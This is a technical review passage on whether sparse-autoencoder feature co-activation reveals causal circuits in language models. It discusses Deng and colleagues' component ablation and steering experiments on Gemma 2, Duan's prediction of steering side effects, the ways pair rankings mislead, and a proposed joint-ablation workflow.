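The most direct test of co-activation as a guide to circuits is by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They presented it at ACL, a conference on language processing, in July 2026. They used Gemma 2 2B with a public SAE of 16,384 features at each layer, and built groups of features from single prompts:

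1. At each layer, they kept every feature that was among the five most active on at least one token.
2. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a Pearson correlation above 0.9.
3. They removed features that fire on more than 1 percent of tokens in a large corpus, and any features left without links.
4. Each remaining connected group became a component.

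A prompt gives three examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", and then an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital city of China is". In a text this short, the correlation mostly measures whether two features fire on the same tokens. Suppose two features fire only on "China" in a 32-token prompt, at strengths of 8 and 3. Their correlation is 1. If the second feature also fires on "Peru" at strength 3, the correlation falls to 0.70 and the two are no longer linked.

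The links run from earlier layers to later ones, but this direction is assumed from the order of the layers, not tested. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a chain of correlated features may represent the same information at successive layers rather than successive steps of a computation.

Deng and colleagues studied three tasks that each combine a concept with a relation. One asks for the capital, currency or main language of ten countries. Another asks for Spanish, French or German translations of eleven words. The last asks for a synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter of eight verbs. The model answered every question correctly without intervention.

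For each prompt, typically only two or three components had a large effect on the output when ablated, and the researchers chose among these by hand. Automatic feature descriptions were a poor guide, since none of the descriptions for components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain. For countries, the researchers looked for components whose removal changed the answer in a sensible way. For translations and verbs, no single component was enough, so they combined several.

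The model originally gave "Beijing" as China's capital with a probability of 97 percent. Ablating the China component changed its top answers to Madrid (39 percent), Warsaw and Rome, so it still named a capital. Ablating the capital component instead made "the", "China" and "Beijing" the most likely tokens, none above 12 percent.

They then tried to replace one answer with another. They ablated the component for the country or relation in the question and amplified another, by adding a fixed share of each feature's maximum activation. The questions were worded differently from the prompts used to build the components. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the new components called for:

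| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, the rate for changing both is close to 0.96 × 0.93 = 0.89, the rate expected if the two changes succeeded independently. Results for Gemma 2 9B on this task were similar, at 93, 97 and 92 percent.

The published probabilities also give a rough second difference. On the question about China's currency, changing both country and relation gave "Abuja" a probability of 70 percent. When only one changed, "Abuja" wasn't among the top five tokens, so its probability was at most 2.4 percent with only the new country and 0.2 percent with only the new relation. The second difference is therefore at least 0.67, although the joint change used slightly higher strengths. This is a large interaction in probability,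 but the two components' effects could still add in logits, even if neither alone can make "Abuja" the top answer.

### What the components leave untested

As a baseline, Deng and colleagues repeated the country experiment with only the most influential feature for each concept and relation. The success rates were 83 percent for a new country, 83 percent for a new relation and 75 percent for both, compared with 96, 93 and 90 percent for full components. They conclude that groups of features represent these concepts. But a component such as the one for China spans nearly all layers, while each feature belongs to only one. Ablating one feature leaves related features at other layers in place, so intervening at more layers may explain part of the gain. A stronger baseline would use groups with the same number of features at the same layers as the components, chosen by decoder alignment or by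 individual effect.

Ablating components sometimes affected other questions. Ablating the country-fact components left accuracy at 100 percent on unrelated country questions and verbs, but lowered it to 93 percent on translations. Ablating the translation components lowered accuracy on other translations to 83 percent but did not affect the other tasks. The verb components were much less specific, and ablating them lowered accuracy to 73 percent on country facts, 64 percent on translations and 63 percent on other verb questions.

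In the verb task, changing the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked, while changing it to first letter worked 81 percent of the time. Deng and colleagues point out that a component can promote Spanish words or city names, but no fixed set of words counts as synonyms. Attention heads may be a better place to look for such relations. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only the country questions, where the method does best.

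The success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the amplification strengths that gave the highest rates on the same evaluation. For new countries, success fell from 96 percent at a strength of 0.10 to 54 percent at 0.20 and 22 percent at 0.25. The researchers also excluded dense features, whose removal made the output incoherent, although a full circuit may need some of them.

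These experiments support the claim that the components are causally important. Amplifying a component can also produce a new answer, but the rest of the model is still active and can contribute to it. The experiments don't test whether a component's features influence one another along the links drawn between them, or whether the chosen components alone can produce the answer when everything else is set to its average.

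Unlike the intervention of Marks and colleagues, this one also discards the SAE's reconstruction errors, because it replaces each layer's activations with the SAE's output. In a smaller test with transcoders instead of SAEs, the method found some translation features that other researchers had selected by hand, but only about 27 percent of the attempted changes succeeded.

### Co-activation and the side effects of steering

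If features that fire together also work together, a feature that fires with many others might be harder to steer without disturbing other features. Duan tested whether statistics computed before steering can predict the side effects of steering. For 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, Duan added the feature's decoder vector at the last token of various texts.

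The effect is stable if the change in the logits points in a similar direction on every text. Collateral effects are changes to other features at a later layer, and Duan counted those that exceeded 0.05.

The co-activation statistics summarise each feature's partners. For feature $f$, dividing the conditional rates $P(j \mid f)$ of all the other features by their sum gives shares $\pi_{fj}$. The entropy is

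$$H_f = -\sum_j \pi_{fj} \log \pi_{fj}$$

A feature that fires equally often with three others has an entropy of 1.10. If the three account for 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of the co-firing, the entropy is 0.64. Duan also used the number of features that fire alongside $f$. Neither statistic identifies those features.

A regression on each group of statistics predicted the side effects of features that it had not seen. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. The last column combines all the statistics except those for activation strength:

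| Model and side effect | Co-activation | Decoder and encoder geometry | Direct effect on logits | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, stability | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-70M, stability | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B, stability | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 small, features changed | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M, features changed | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
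| Gemma 2 2B, features changed | 0.11 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.38 |

Co-activation was usually a weaker predictor than geometry or logits. In GPT-2 small, the strongest single predictor was decoder crowding (the average absolute cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbours), which correlated at 0.47 with the number of features changed.

Co-activation did better in two cases. It predicted the effective number of later features that steering moved better than geometry or logits did, though only narrowly in Gemma, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.28. In Llama, it also best predicted stability after Duan removed the part explained by effect size and activation strength. The correlation was 0.21 for co-activation, 0.15 for geometry and 0.07 for logits. With a dictionary four times as large and a correction for effect size alone, the correlation was 0.28 for co-activation and about 0.11 for each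 of the others.

Duan then selected features that the regression predicted would steer cleanly or messily, and tested them on new texts. In GPT-2 small, the clean group was more stable than the messy group (0.61 against 0.54) and changed fewer other features per unit of effect. In Llama, the clean group also changed fewer other features per unit of effect (0.21 against 0.28) but wasn't significantly more stable. None of these selections used co-activation alone.

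The results therefore offer limited support for using co-activation to anticipate side effects, and they don't cover individual pairs of features. Testing pairs would mean steering feature $f$ and checking whether the features that change are the ones that most often fire with it. The comparison should control for decoder alignment, because steering along one feature's direction also changes the measured activations of aligned features.

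### How a ranking of pairs can mislead

A shared cause can give two features a high score without any link between them. Suppose the word "China" activates an early feature for the country and a later feature for porcelain, both directly from the token. In a prompt where no other word activates either, they have a correlation of 1. But ablating the country feature leaves the porcelain feature unchanged, and only the country feature affects the answer "Beijing". All of Deng and colleagues' components consist of features with correlations above 0.9, yet most of the components had little effect on the model's answer.

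Counting how often features fire together can also miss linked features that seldom fire on the same token. In the relative-clause circuit, the feature that detects a singular subject fires on "athlete", while the features it influences fire later in the sentence, so a count of joint firings on single tokens would give these pairs a low score. Similarly, the "China" and "capital" features end up in separate components because they fire on different tokens and a correlation across tokens doesn't link them, even though the answer depends on both. Counting over whole sentences would include such pairs, along with many unrelated ones.

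Some mechanisms need three features. Translating a verb into the Spanish past tense, for example, depends on the verb, the language and the tense. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when features for all three are present and 0 otherwise. The verb and language features have a second difference of 1 in the past tense but 0 in any other. If 2 percent of the texts where they fire together are in the past tense, their average score is 0.02, lower than that of a pair that always interacts at a strength of 0.1. Testing all triples is rarely practical. The 64 active features on a single token form 41,664 triples, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has more than 700 billion.

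A backup component is still harder to find, because it is inactive until something else fails. Suppose feature A normally produces an answer, and feature B fires only when A is absent:

| Condition | A | B | Answer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B removed | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | No |

Features A and B never fire together, and ablating either one alone makes it look unimportant. In ordinary redundancy, both features are active in the original run, so a test of all active pairs would include them. Here, B is inactive in the original run, so that test would miss it. Finding B requires ablating A, running the model again and looking for features that have become active.

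Deng and colleagues may have seen something similar when they replaced the word "fish" in translation questions. The model often answered with translations of other words related to water. For example, when they changed "fish" to "here", it gave the Spanish and German words for "sea". They suggest that other knowledge about water remained active after they removed the fish component. This evidence is anecdotal, and the other features may have been active all along, which would make this partial redundancy rather than a backup.

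### From screening to joint ablation

A search that starts from co-activation could guard against these errors by working in this order:

1. Count joint firings on a large corpus and on prompts for the task. Compare the counts with chance, and include pairs that fire on different tokens of the same prompt.
2. Group near-duplicates, and check whether a third feature explains the remaining associations.
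3. Estimate the indirect effect of every feature on the task, and add those that the ranking missed.
4. Change each earlier feature and measure the later ones to establish direction and path.
5. Ablate the candidates separately and together, and look for features that become active afterwards.
6. Fix the group and all thresholds, then test it on held-out prompts. Keep only the group, then remove only the group, and compare the results with those for other groups of the same size, layers and firing rates.

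The experiments with countries support screening on task prompts, because a few of the resulting components controlled the answers. The evidence for conditioning on other features comes from graphs that were stable across samples of text, not from circuits. The work by Marks and colleagues supports estimating single effects and links, as well as the two tests on held-out prompts. For joint ablation, Ma and colleagues showed that pairwise terms improve predictions for features active at one layer, but they didn't look for features that become active after an ablation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments show that the effect of a larger intervention can be mistaken for a joint effect, so the last step needs matched controls.

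None of these studies carried out the whole sequence, so it isn't clear how much screening by co-activation first helps. Once a researcher has chosen a behaviour, attribution patching can estimate every feature's effect on it with three passes through the model per pair of inputs. This takes little more work than recording co-activations and provides evidence closer to what a circuit claim requires. Screening by co-activation is more useful before anyone has chosen a behaviour, but Marks and colleagues used an alternative there too, automatically grouping a model's predictions into thousands of behaviours and then finding a circuit for each.
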